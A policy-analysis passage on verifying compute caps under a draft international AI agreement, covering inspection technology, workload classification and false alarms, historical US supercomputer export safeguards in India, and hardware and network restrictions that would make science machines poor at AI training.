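Article VII of the MIRI draft provides for continuous verification at every declared cluster. It lists six methods: in-person inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms, declarations of each workload, re-running workloads, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The Coalition Technical Body would decide which to use where. Inspectors and cameras are the most widely accepted. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and five include cameras, but only three include re-running.

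Permanent inspection has good precedents. Scher and colleagues mention that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stayed outside former missile factories and weighed or scanned the vehicles that left. Scher and colleagues think watching a data centre from its perimeter would similarly provide clues but not be enough to rule out forbidden training.

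The draft nevertheless allows sites that matter to national security to give foreign inspectors less physical access, with more automated monitoring and stricter security during visits. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are more likely to accept an agreement on those terms, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other states may find them unfair. A greater problem is that lighter access replaces inspectors, who are available now, with technology that mostly isn't ready. That may be tolerable for a modest military cluster, but the risk would outweigh the benefit at an exempt centre, where the machine is large enough to train a prohibited AI within months.

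### How ready the technology is

Based on published research and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They think each layer could, if fully developed, verify compliance by itself, so verification would still work if one layer failed.

| Layer | What inspectors would use | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
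| Security features on chips | Records of what each chip ran | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | Needs suitable devices and a method of analysis |
| Analog sensors | Power readings, combined with re-running | Needs better models of workloads, and trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready, but effectiveness unclear |
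| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Precedented, but effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Human sources and intercepted communications | In use, but other states can't easily check the findings |

Checks that rely on people may work better at a shared centre, with its mixed staff, than at a secret national laboratory. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, so that an employee with something to report would not stand out.

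Scher and colleagues consider two to five years a realistic estimate for chip-based mechanisms that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of a secure processor, attached to an existing chip, in less than two years. They expect most other methods to need years of research, but argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

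Work in 2026 has not removed the need for that access. In May, over 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) to discuss re-running, sensors and ways of checking secret data without revealing it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* describes another design, which would sample network links unpredictably, but the accompanying discussion suggests starting with finished models because methods for verifying training are not ready.

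Most of this research also addresses a different problem, which is how to check that an AI company's work matches its declarations. A science centre must instead show that a job isn't AI training at all. Baker and colleagues only briefly list options for doing this. The operator could move the job to chips not specialised for AI, or do the same task with a neural network that existing methods can check. Inspectors could develop a verification protocol for the particular simulation, or classify the job from its code or its pattern of data movement. If the work is not sensitive, they could inspect everything. For an openly published climate model, full inspection takes the least work and is probably the best option.

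### Recognising a program from its behaviour

Between 2015 and 2017, Copos and Peisert ran an experiment at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to test whether a monitor can identify programs without seeing their code. They put one electrical sensor on a rack of 36 nodes with ordinary processors and recorded the current 120 times a second. They collected 50 runs of each test program, all of which were benchmarks that imitate scientific work. They then divided the recordings into two-second windows, grouped the windows in fours, and trained a classifier to match each group to a program.

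The results are reported as precision (the share of identifications that were correct) and recall (the share of a program's actual appearances that the classifier found).

| Program | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| AMG, GTC and MINIFE (imitations of full scientific applications) | 100% | 100% |
| BT (fluid-dynamics solver) | 94% | 97% |
| SP (fluid-dynamics solver) | 94% | 84% |
| LU (fluid-dynamics solver) | 89% | 100% |
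| MG (multi-grid solver) | 100% | 55% |
| EP (calculations with little communication) | 51% | 76% |
| CG (conjugate gradient method) | 50% | 3% |
| IS (sorting whole numbers) | 17% | 100% |

The classifier did best on demanding programs with distinctive rhythms, which is encouraging because large AI training runs are demanding too. It often confused EP with CG, and it labelled so many other programs as IS that five out of six IS labels were wrong. Two other programs produced no results. Accuracy fell when Copos and Peisert mixed in recordings of other programs to imitate a shared rack, though they could still distinguish MINIFE from ten others with about 93 percent precision and recall.

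Other researchers have used richer data. Peisert and Whalen had earlier sorted programs by type of computation, using calls to the Message Passing Interface, the standard library through which simulations exchange data. *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (2024) describes a later classifier that used more than 700 system measurements. Another project it describes grouped jobs by readings from counters inside the processors, but sometimes put the same application in several groups. The 2024 paper itself compares the program files instead.

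None of this work tested an exempt centre. The Berkeley experiment did not include AI training or AI chips, and the classifier could recognise only programs it had already seen. Copos and Peisert also did not test it against users trying to deceive it. They mention that between 10 and 50 applications typically make up 60 to 80 percent of a scientific centre's workload. Inspectors could therefore build a library of approved programs and check whether each job behaves like the program its user declared, which is easier than identifying an unknown program.

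### What a 1 percent false-alarm rate means

A classifier that does well in a laboratory can still produce mostly false alarms at an exempt centre, where forbidden training should be extremely rare. If the ten programs in the Berkeley results had appeared equally often, the figures for BT would imply that the classifier wrongly reported BT in about 0.7 percent of the other cases. That error rate would be tolerable in the experiment because a tenth of the cases would really be BT.

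Suppose a centre runs 10,000 jobs a month and one of them is forbidden. A monitor catches 95 percent of forbidden jobs and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of honest ones:

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

true alarms = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

chance that an alarm is true = 0.95 ÷ (100 + 0.95) ≈ 1%

If each alarm takes an inspector a day to resolve, the centre needs about five inspectors for this work alone, and they will spend 99 percent of their time on innocent scientists. They may start to assume that every alarm is false. So many alarms would also strain relations between the owners, because a rival government could cite 100 unexplained alarms a month as evidence of cheating.

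Inspectors could add a second test with the same error rates and act only when both tests raised an alarm. If the two tests' mistakes were unrelated, this would reduce false alarms to about one a month and lower the chance of catching the forbidden job to 90 percent. In practice the mistakes will overlap, since both tests are likely to misclassify an unusual program. If the second test wrongly confirmed a fifth of the first test's false alarms, 20 a month would remain.

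Inspectors can also concentrate on large jobs. If 85 percent of jobs use a single node, as on Perlmutter, checking only the multi-node jobs reduces the false alarms to 15. Compute accounting would have to cover the small jobs by adding up each project's total compute use.

How long a monitor collects data before raising an alarm also matters. A 75-day climate simulation contains 810,000 of the eight-second groups used at Berkeley, so a 1 percent error rate on each group would produce 8,100 false alarms from that job alone. The monitor should use hours or days of data to assess each job, and inspectors should normally investigate while the job continues. Halting all 100 jobs for up to three days each would burden the scientists far more than the inspectors.

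### Supercomputers exported under guard

The United States has already tried to restrict foreign supercomputers to approved science. Supercomputers of the 1980s could help design nuclear weapons as well as forecast the weather, and the main makers were American and Japanese. According to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998), the United States and Japan negotiated a "Supercomputer Safeguard Plan" in 1984 for exports to all countries except themselves and Canada.

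India was the hardest case. It wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. A supercomputer could produce a 10-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150. But India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and bought many of its weapons from the Soviet Union. American negotiators initially wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections. India objected that this infringed its sovereignty, and the talks stalled for a year. By December 1986 the United States had reportedly dropped both demands, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

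The two governments signed an agreement in October 1987, after India gave up its request for a two-processor Cray XMP-24 and accepted the single-processor XMP-14 (Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* put the price at $20 million). An Indian minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, in 1987 that the smaller model met India's needs and that the two models used identical processors. Another minister told the Rajya Sabha in 1988 that India had signed the purchase contract on 5 May that year. The weather centre that received the machine, NCMRWF, dates its dedication to 25 March 1989, more than three years after the negotiations began.

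**The safeguards** were strict despite the American concessions. The computer remained under direct US security until 1994, and the United States barred its use for nuclear and space research, according to Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*. A later set of standard terms, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, gives a good idea of how such controls worked day to day. The buyer's security staff had to:

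- inspect programs as necessary and remove any that broke the licence;
- approve every user and control the passwords;
- keep usage logs for at least two years;
- prevent remote access unless the US government had authorised it.

US officials could inspect the site at short notice, analyse any program and compare the logs with the licence. The buyer also needed permission to move or upgrade the machine. An exempt centre would need most of the same rules, but banning remote access would make it almost useless to an international community of scientists.

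The monitoring did have some effect. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that the weather centre had turned away aeronautical engineers who wanted the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach 1993) reports that the manufacturer, which had another machine to sell, cited this as proof that its safeguards worked. The refusal is decent evidence that the weather centre controlled access, since the engineers presumably would not have complained to the press if they had been allowed to use the machine. But they had asked openly, so the episode doesn't show whether inspectors would have noticed a weapons calculation disguised as a forecast.

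That machine was a $10 million Cray for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials argued for two years about how to prevent its use for nuclear weapons and missiles, until India withdrew in December 1992. By then the technology was 11 years old and Cray could not find another buyer. Business Standard later reported that new American approval rules were likely to delay a replacement for the weather service's ageing Cray.

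India responded by building its own supercomputers. Within three years, a $10 million government programme produced the Param, which linked up to 256 small, widely available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, though far less powerful than Cray's best. It cost $350,000, and buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. India's nuclear research centre and a defence laboratory also built machines. India could use all of these without foreign restrictions.

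The new computers were not full substitutes at first. Engineers struggled to move the weather centre's forecasting program to the Param, and one who had worked on it said that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. He had since joined Cray's parent company, and the head of the Param programme disputed his account. Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* reported that another Indian machine, the Flosolver, was expected to cost 5 million rupees against 200 million for the Cray, but that a small version ran the forecasting code more slowly. In 1996 even the nuclear research centre wanted a Cray for its fastest work. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) explains that parallel hardware of this kind was of little use without good system software, which took years to develop.

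Gary Milhollin, an American campaigner against nuclear proliferation, thought that India's need to build its own computer vindicated the policy. He had a point, because the controls delayed India and left it with a less convenient machine. But they also gave it a strong reason to develop computers that no American could inspect. A state under a compute cap would find this harder than India did, because it would need advanced chips from one of very few factories, and a large home-made cluster would itself break the agreement. The lesson about delay still applies, because a state has less reason to stay in the agreement if the licensing body spends two years arguing about safeguards.

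The wider export system also weakened as computers improved. Johnston records that the United States raised its definition of a supercomputer roughly tenfold in 1993. After another increase, machines below 7,000 million theoretical operations per second no longer needed a security plan. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes how the new threshold allowed the sale of a computer to a classified Israeli site that US staff could not enter, even though American officials had voted against the export.

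Under the looser rules, approved export licences for powerful computers fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. GAO's *Export Controls*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the government had incomplete information about these exports and that its checks after delivery had become less useful. In 1997 American-made computers turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, and opponents of the looser rules blamed them for this. States should therefore end an exempt centre's monitoring duties only after deciding that its machine can no longer train a dangerous AI, not merely because faster computers have become common.

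### Confidentiality for researchers and states

Inspectors who read every program and result will see unpublished discoveries, industrial designs and perhaps medical records. Researchers may worry that rivals will get their ideas before publication, and companies may stay away. The standard American safeguard terms gave officials access to programs and two years of logs. A jointly owned centre would have to give similar access to inspectors from several countries, any of whom might later work for a competitor.

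Some precautions are cheap. Inspectors can read logs on site under supervision and take no copies away, as they do at nuclear facilities. The centre can open a random sample of the inspectors' monitoring devices to check for hidden functions. Baker and colleagues also suggest deleting sensitive data after a few days if no discrepancy appears, encrypting it, or letting its owners keep it until inspectors ask for it. They estimate that storing the data people send to a large AI model adds around 0.01 percent to the cost of processing it. Storing data from simulations is less convenient because their saved states are so large.

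States have secrets to protect, and some will object to inspection on principle, as India did. Goodman and colleagues, a group of American and Russian specialists, also favoured restraint because a country can't demonstrate good faith if the other side controls everything it does. They recommended building trust in small steps. A joint study by the two countries' science academies had already proposed that American officials monitor detailed usage logs from computers exported to Russia. Sharing logs would be a reasonable first step for ordinary supercomputers under a monitoring regime. An exempt centre leaves less room for gradual trust, because one undetected training run could do irreversible harm.

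The simplest solution is to require openness from anyone who uses the machine. Many climate, materials and fusion researchers intend to publish anyway, and CERN already requires publication. Researchers could show inspectors their code at the start and release their results to the public at the end, after a short delay so that nobody else publishes first. Military and commercial users who cannot accept this would have to use computers below the cap.

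Medical research is harder to exclude, because the public benefit may be large and patients have not agreed to let foreign inspectors read their records. Inspectors could examine the program and the format of the data, and test the program on artificial records. They would be less certain how the program used the real records, so these projects should get a smaller share of the machine. Most could run on a computer within the cap if the cap were 10,000 H100s, but if it were 16, some researchers would have to either compromise their patients' privacy or give up the work.

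## Building exempt machines that are poor at training AI

Inspection would be easier if an exempt machine were too slow to train a large AI. Its designers could use ordinary processors instead of AI chips, allow only high-precision arithmetic, install less memory, or slow the links between chips. A useful restriction has to slow training much more than it slows simulation. It also has to be hard to undo, because the host state controls the building and could break the agreement.

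### How real machines compare

Simulations commonly use 64-bit precision, while AI training uses 16-bit or 8-bit precision. The ratio between a machine's speeds at the higher and lower precisions roughly indicates which kind of work it suits.

Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer in Kobe, has 158,976 nodes and no AI chips. Speeds given by Kondo (2025) in the press briefing *富岳NEXT開発体制始動記念式典 記者ブリーフィング* show that it is four times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as at 64-bit. A machine with no special provision for AI should have about this ratio, because an arithmetic unit that handles one 64-bit number at a time can handle four 16-bit numbers instead. JUPITER, with its superchips, is a mixed system. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*, describes an example of a current AI system, a planned 140-megawatt site that the Japanese consortium Noetra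 will build with 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

| Machine | 64-bit speed (10^18 FLOP/s) | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 16-bit ÷ 64-bit | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku | 0.54 | 2.15 | None listed | 4 | 2,170 |
| JUPITER | About 1 (measured) | 24 | 47 | 24 | 24,000 |
| Noetra (planned) | 0.91 | 110 | 481 | 121 | 111,000 |
| FugakuNEXT (planned) | At least 3.0 | At least 150 | At least 300 | 50 | 152,000 |

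The Noetra machine will be only 1.7 times as fast as Fugaku at 64-bit arithmetic, but it is equivalent to 51 times as many H100s. That ratio still understates its value for AI, because its Rubin chips are especially fast at 8-bit arithmetic. The MIRI draft also defines an H100-equivalent by total processing performance, which is the operation rate multiplied by the number of bits. The machine is equivalent to about 243,000 H100s on that measure, using 8-bit speeds.

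### Ordinary processors

A machine like Fugaku would be a poor choice for frontier training because, at half its peak 16-bit speed, it would need about three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But it would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 11 days, so it would still need inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an agreement could exclude data centres without AI chips from monitoring, but warn that several medium-sized sites might train a model together.

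The main drawback for scientists would be higher electricity use. Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts, while its successor FugakuNEXT should deliver more than five times the 64-bit speed on at most 40. That would be about four times the speed per megawatt, close to the difference ICON's developers found between ordinary processors and accelerators.

Fugaku lacks the matrix units of an AI chip, and a software update can't add them. To add them, the host would have to obtain and install thousands of accelerators, which other states might notice if they were tracking chip sales.

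This protection will weaken as ordinary processors gain AI units. Fujitsu planned to ship its Monaka processor in November 2026 without a dedicated AI unit, according to *Fujitsu Monaka exports AI chips globally* (Peddie, 2026). Monaka-X will add one in 2029, along with support for Nvidia's technology for linking processors to accelerators. The processors specified for FugakuNEXT have a 16-bit to 64-bit ratio of 31, compared with Fugaku's four. Even without the machine's accelerators, they would equal about 1,500 H100s. A licence should therefore specify which arithmetic units a chip may contain, rather than only requiring ordinary processors.

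### High-precision arithmetic only

Article VII of the MIRI draft allows the Coalition Technical Body to restrict the numerical precision of chips to tell AI from other work. If chips could perform only 64-bit operations, Fugaku would train AI at a quarter of its 16-bit speed, and a Rubin chip at less than a hundredth. All 27,500 chips at the Noetra site would together train about as fast as 920 H100s.

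How long the restriction would last depends on where it is implemented. An administrator can reverse an operating system setting within minutes. A limit in the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, is harder to remove, though a capable state might manage it. If the manufacturer never built the low-precision units, or permanently disconnected them, the host would need new chips to get around the restriction.

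A reported breach of Fugaku is one reason to distrust software settings. Xinhua's *Unauthorized access detected on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer* (2026) reports that an outsider gained unauthorised access to its operating system. RIKEN, the research institute that runs Fugaku, suspended the machine in November 2026 and gave no date for restoring it. A host state would have far more access to its own machine than an intruder has.

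The MIRI draft would also need a different measure of computing power for such machines. Total processing performance multiplies a machine's speed by the bit length of its operations, so a version of Fugaku with only 64-bit units would still count as 2,170 H100s, even though it would train AI at a quarter of the real machine's speed. Inspectors could instead time the machine as it trained a standard model.

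The larger problem is that chipmakers are moving in the opposite direction. Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026), in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*, list the peak speeds of three recent Nvidia chips:

| Chip | 64-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | 16-bit | 8-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 37 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
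| B300 | 1.2 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 150 |
| Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 250 |

Nvidia reduced 64-bit speed by 97 percent between the B200 and the B300. The Rubin chip restores most of that speed, but its 8-bit speed is nearly four times the B200's. Scientists are responding by doing 64-bit work on the 8-bit units.

### The Ozaki scheme

The Ozaki scheme calculates the product of two 64-bit matrices from many products of low-precision matrices. There are two main versions. The first cuts each number into slices and multiplies the slices. The second, which Uchino and colleagues adapted to 8-bit floating-point units, uses remainders:

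1. The program multiplies each row of the first matrix, and each column of the second, by a power of two and drops the fractions. Both matrices now contain only whole numbers. Almost all of the scheme's error arises in this step.
2. It takes 12 whole numbers, called moduli, no two of which share a factor. They include 1089, 1024 and 961. Their product has to be more than twice as large as any entry the answer could contain.
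3. It divides every entry by each modulus and keeps the remainder, which gives 12 pairs of matrices with small entries.
4. It splits each remainder into two parts, so that remainder = s × first part + second part. Each part lies between −16 and 16, a range in which the 8-bit format can represent every whole number exactly.
5. The 8-bit units multiply the parts. Multiplying two split numbers normally takes four products, but three are enough here. If the modulus equals s², one product is always a multiple of it and leaves no remainder. For other moduli, an algebraic shortcut called the Karatsuba method does the same job with three. The totals are small enough for the chip to add them without rounding, provided that each sum has no more than 65,536 terms.
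6. The program works out each entry of the answer from its 12 remainders. Only one whole number in the allowed range can have that set of remainders, by a result called the Chinese remainder theorem.
7. It reverses the scaling from the first step.

Multiplying 12 by 17 shows why remainders are enough. With the moduli 7, 8 and 9, the remainders of 12 are 5, 4 and 3, and those of 17 are 3, 1 and 8. Multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives 1, 4 and 6. The only number from 0 to 503 with those remainders is 204, the right answer, and multiplying the remainders never produced a number larger than 24.

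A 64-bit floating-point number carries 53 bits of precision, so the exact product of two of them can need 106 bits, and the 12 moduli provide more than 110. The calculation takes 36 multiplications of 8-bit matrices, or 37 in a more accurate mode, while the slicing version needs 121 for full accuracy. The remainder scheme needs only 14 or 15 multiplications on 8-bit integer units, but Nvidia has cut those units back sharply.

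In tests by Uchino and colleagues, speed depended heavily on the chip and the size of the matrices. On a B200, when the output matrix was 16,384 by 16,384, the floating-point version ran at 0.7 to 1.9 times the speed of the chip's own 64-bit arithmetic, and the integer version at 1.3 to 3.9 times. When the output matrix was 1,024 by 1,024, both versions were slower than ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. On the RTX 5080, a consumer graphics chip with weak 64-bit units, the floating-point version was 3.7 to 9.4 times as fast as the chip's own 64-bit arithmetic. The floating-point version's accuracy on normally distributed test numbers was close to that of Nvidia's emulation software at about 55 bits, slightly more than the 53 that a 64-bit number holds.

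The gains on Rubin should be larger. Dividing its 8-bit speed by 37 gives a ceiling of 473 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Matsuoka (2026), in *Ozaki 2.5*, projects only about 235 trillion for large square matrices, because converting the inputs into remainders also takes time. This projection comes from a model rather than a measurement, but Nvidia advertises about 200 trillion for emulated 64-bit multiplication on the same chip.

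### What a precision limit would cost science

If a licence disabled everything below 64 bits, a Rubin chip's speed on large matrix products would fall from about 200 trillion operations per second to 33 trillion. Materials scientists who depend on such products would see those calculations run at about a sixth of the speed. A B300 would manage only 1.2 trillion, a thirtieth of its predecessor's speed. The limit would still slow AI training more than science, but scientists might reasonably question the centre's choice of chips.

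Work that does not consist mainly of large matrix products would lose less. Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, argues that 8-bit units could carry most of the matrix work in simulations, but lists exceptions. Three-dimensional Fourier transforms on a B300 would take about five to seven times as long as the chip's memory speed should allow. With present software, the 64-bit units would still be better for multiplying a matrix that is mostly zeros by a single vector. The argument is notable because Matsuoka directs the RIKEN centre that runs Fugaku, a machine built on 64-bit arithmetic.

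Emulation is already entering ordinary use. Matsuoka notes that Nvidia added Ozaki-style emulation to its standard mathematics library in October 2025, and that the US Genesis Mission has named it as a fallback for accurate science on AI chips. AMD's marketing of its MI430X suggests that at least one large chipmaker doubts that emulation is enough. If competition keeps strong 64-bit units on the market, a precision limit will remain more practical. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends the scheme to 4-bit units, so scientists may come to rely on even lower precision.

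A possible compromise is to lock the chip so that programs can request a complete emulated 64-bit multiplication but cannot use the 8-bit units directly. Scientists would keep the emulation, but a Rubin chip running at 200 trillion operations per second would train AI at about 1 percent of its 8-bit speed. The lock would have to be in firmware or hardware, and the licensing body would have to trust whoever could issue new firmware.

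### FugakuNEXT

Japan's plans for Fugaku's successor show how unwelcome a precision limit would be. RIKEN is developing FugakuNEXT with Fujitsu and Nvidia and expects it to begin operating around 2030. It will be the country's first flagship supercomputer to use GPUs as accelerators, according to insideHPC's *RIKEN Teams with Fujitsu and NVIDIA on FugakuNEXT HPC-AI Platform* (2025). The specification calls for at least 3,400 nodes. Compared with Fugaku, 64-bit speed would rise less than sixfold, while 16-bit speed would rise about seventyfold.

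RIKEN still plans to include 64-bit hardware. The August 2025 briefing set a minimum of 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the accelerators, and Matsuoka (2025), in *The Convergence of HPC AI and Quantum*, gave 3.0 × 10^18 two months later. But much of the planned improvement for scientists comes from other sources. Matsuoka's (2025) slides for the project's opening ceremony attribute a gain of 2 to 8 times to mixed precision and emulation, and 10 to 20 times to AI models that replace parts of a simulation. A machine restricted to 64-bit arithmetic would lose the first gain and probably most of the second.

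The same hardware would make FugakuNEXT a very capable AI machine. RIKEN's *Basic Design Technical Report for the New Flagship System "FugakuNEXT"* (2026) sets goals of at least 50 × 10^18 operations per second in actual AI work and 5 to 10 times Fugaku's performance on existing scientific programs. At that AI speed, the machine could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 23 days. RIKEN also aims to build the first machine with 8-bit AI performance on the scale of 10^21 operations per second, according to its project page, *FugakuNEXT*. Making the machine poor at AI would mean abandoning one of its central purposes, so Japan would presumably prefer intrusive inspection.

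### Memory and operating speed

Limiting memory is the least promising approach. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, so a trillion-parameter model needs 16 TB plus working space. The 1.25 km ICON simulation needed chips with 197 TB of memory in total, so any limit tight enough to prevent the training would rule out the climate model first. Less memory would also interfere with emulation. For matrices of 16,384 rows and columns, Uchino and colleagues calculate that the 8-bit floating-point version needs 55 GB of temporary space, although the matrices themselves occupy only 6.4 GB. Programs can save memory by working in smaller blocks, but they run somewhat slower. A memory limit would at least be hard to reverse, because manufacturers seal fast memory into the same package as the processor and nobody can simply plug in more.

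The MIRI draft also permits limits on a chip's operation rate or on its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads and writes data. Scher and colleagues included these limits mainly to separate running finished AI models from training them. The two limits affect simulation very differently.

Many simulations update each cell from its own value and those of its six neighbours. Matsuoka estimates that this takes about half an operation for each byte the chip reads. A Rubin chip reads 22 trillion bytes per second, so the simulation can use only about 11 trillion operations per second. A limit of 33 trillion operations per second at any precision would not slow the simulation, but it would slow 16-bit training by a factor of 121. Halving memory bandwidth would halve the simulation's speed. Since memory was the bottleneck in 81 percent of jobs on Perlmutter, limiting operations looks much better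 for science than limiting bandwidth, although users with large matrix products would lose the benefit of emulation.

This works only on chips with adequate 64-bit units. The same simulation could use 4 trillion operations per second on a B300, but the chip's native 64-bit units supply about a third of that. Emulating the rest would take many more 8-bit operations than the limit allowed.

The ideal exempt machine would therefore combine very fast memory, decent 64-bit units and hardly any low-precision ones. Fugaku is fairly close, with about 14 times as much memory bandwidth per 16-bit operation as a Rubin chip. A modern version would be more secure than a restricted AI chip because it would have no hidden speed to unlock, but manufacturers might see little profit in designing a chip for one or two exempt centres. Scher and Thiergart include chips that can do only selected AI tasks among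 the projects that need to start early, and a simulation chip would also need an early start.

### The network

The draft's remaining limit is on the bandwidth and delay between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. A trained AI can answer questions inside such a group because its text needs little bandwidth, but training across several groups would be difficult because they would have to exchange gradients over the slow links. Inspectors could impose the limit with small changes to existing equipment, without seeing anyone's code.

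A climate simulation might still run under a moderate version of this limit. Suppose the 20,480 superchips in the largest ICON run formed 160 such groups. Each group would hold a patch of about 2 million columns, with some 5,700 along its edges. If each column has 90 levels and 20 variables, as estimated earlier, and each step covers 10 simulated seconds, sending the edge values once per step would take about 10 gigabits per second. Real models exchange data several times per step, so 100 gigabits per second would be a safer allowance. The messages would also have to arrive within milliseconds, because the model takes about 15 steps per second.

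Training depends more on bandwidth than on delay. The gradient of a model with 100 billion parameters takes 16 seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second. A training step on 4 million tokens (fragments of words) takes about an eighth of a second to compute on the same superchips. Ordinary training would therefore run more than a hundred times slower. A network with low bandwidth and short delays would in principle suit the climate model but hinder AI training.

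But the developer could have the groups train separately for 500 steps and then combine their results. Each minute of computation would need only 16 seconds of communication, so the limit would no longer prevent training, though training might be less efficient. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to make verification harder in general. The limit would also greatly slow plasma and materials programs whose Fourier transforms involve every chip.

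Connecting each chip only to its neighbours would help even less. Chips can average their gradients by passing pieces around a ring, and each chip sends about twice the gradient's size in data, however many chips take part. Google trains large models on chips connected to their neighbours in a grid.

A host could also undo a network limit faster than most other limits. If the limit is a setting in the switches, the equipment that directs traffic between chips, an administrator can change it. If it depends on slow cables or missing switches, the host needs parts and technicians. The licence could forbid the centre from keeping spares, but the host could store them elsewhere, and fitting a cable takes far less time than making a chip.

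## How fast an exempt centre could be turned to frontier training

If a host state broke the agreement, an exempt centre would give it thousands of chips that were already connected and running. The time saved would depend on the size of the AI the state wanted to train and how long reassembling its capped chips would otherwise take.

The breakout formula has a version for each route:

with the exempt centre: time = S + C / (E × r × u)

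with capped chips: time = R + C / (A × r × u)

As before, C is the number of operations in the run, r is a chip's peak speed and u is the fraction of that speed achieved. E is the size of the exempt centre and A is the size of the cluster the state could reassemble, both in H100-equivalents. R is the reassembly time. S is the switching time, or how long the host needs to stop the simulations, install training software, load the data and test everything. Nobody has measured S for a science machine. A week or two seems plausible, since the chips and cables stay where they are.

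On the MIRI draft's assumptions (8-bit arithmetic at half the peak speed), one H100 performs about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 11,700 chip-days and a run of 10^27 takes 11.7 million. Dividing the chip-days by the number of chips gives the training time, shown here without the switching time:

| Training run | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 24,000 (about the size of JUPITER) | 72,000 (three such centres) |
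|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2.8 hours | 70 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 28 hours | 12 hours | 4 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 117 days | 49 days | 16 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 19 months | 8 months | 81 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3.2 years | 16 months | 5 months |

For runs up to 10^24 FLOP, the host would probably spend longer on switching than on training.

### How much computing a frontier model takes

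Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public data on AI computing, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh's *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (2026) relays a newer New York Times estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 operations, about twice as many. *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), an article on the Chinese gaming site 3DM, reports that OpenAI's president said the company trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. As a rough check, if each chip is about as fast as a B200, 100,000 of them would perform 10^27 operations in seven weeks, which is a believable length for a training run.

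Some very capable models have needed much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, and that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, probably used more.

A state might need 10^27 FLOP to match the largest known training run, or 10^26 if its engineers were as good as Anthropic's. A centre the size of JUPITER would take 16 months to perform 10^27 FLOP and seven weeks to perform 10^26.

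### When the exempt centre would finish first

Suppose the state could reassemble so many chips that the training run itself took almost no time. The exempt centre would then finish first only if it completed the run within the reassembly time. Ignoring the switching time, its size would have to exceed:

E = C / (r × u × R)

| Training run | R = 1 month | R = 3 months | R = 6 months | R = 12 months |
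|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 385 | 130 | 64 | 32 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 38,000 | 13,000 | 6,400 | 3,200 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 190,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 380,000 | 130,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |

If reassembly takes six months, a centre the size of JUPITER is nearly four times as large as needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but less than half as large as needed for one of 10^27 FLOP.

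The six-month figure is an assumption. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the time needed to build an AI data centre among some 400 open research questions. The best clues come from related tasks. The MIRI draft gives states 120 days to gather their covered clusters into declared facilities, and Scher and colleagues warn that this could take longer than finding the chips, because states might have to build more data-centre space first. That process is cooperative, however, and the chips only have to be housed, not connected for one large training run. Finke's figure for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre is also about four months. A state might beat both figures if it kept buildings and cables ready, but it would probably take longer if it were trying to avoid notice.

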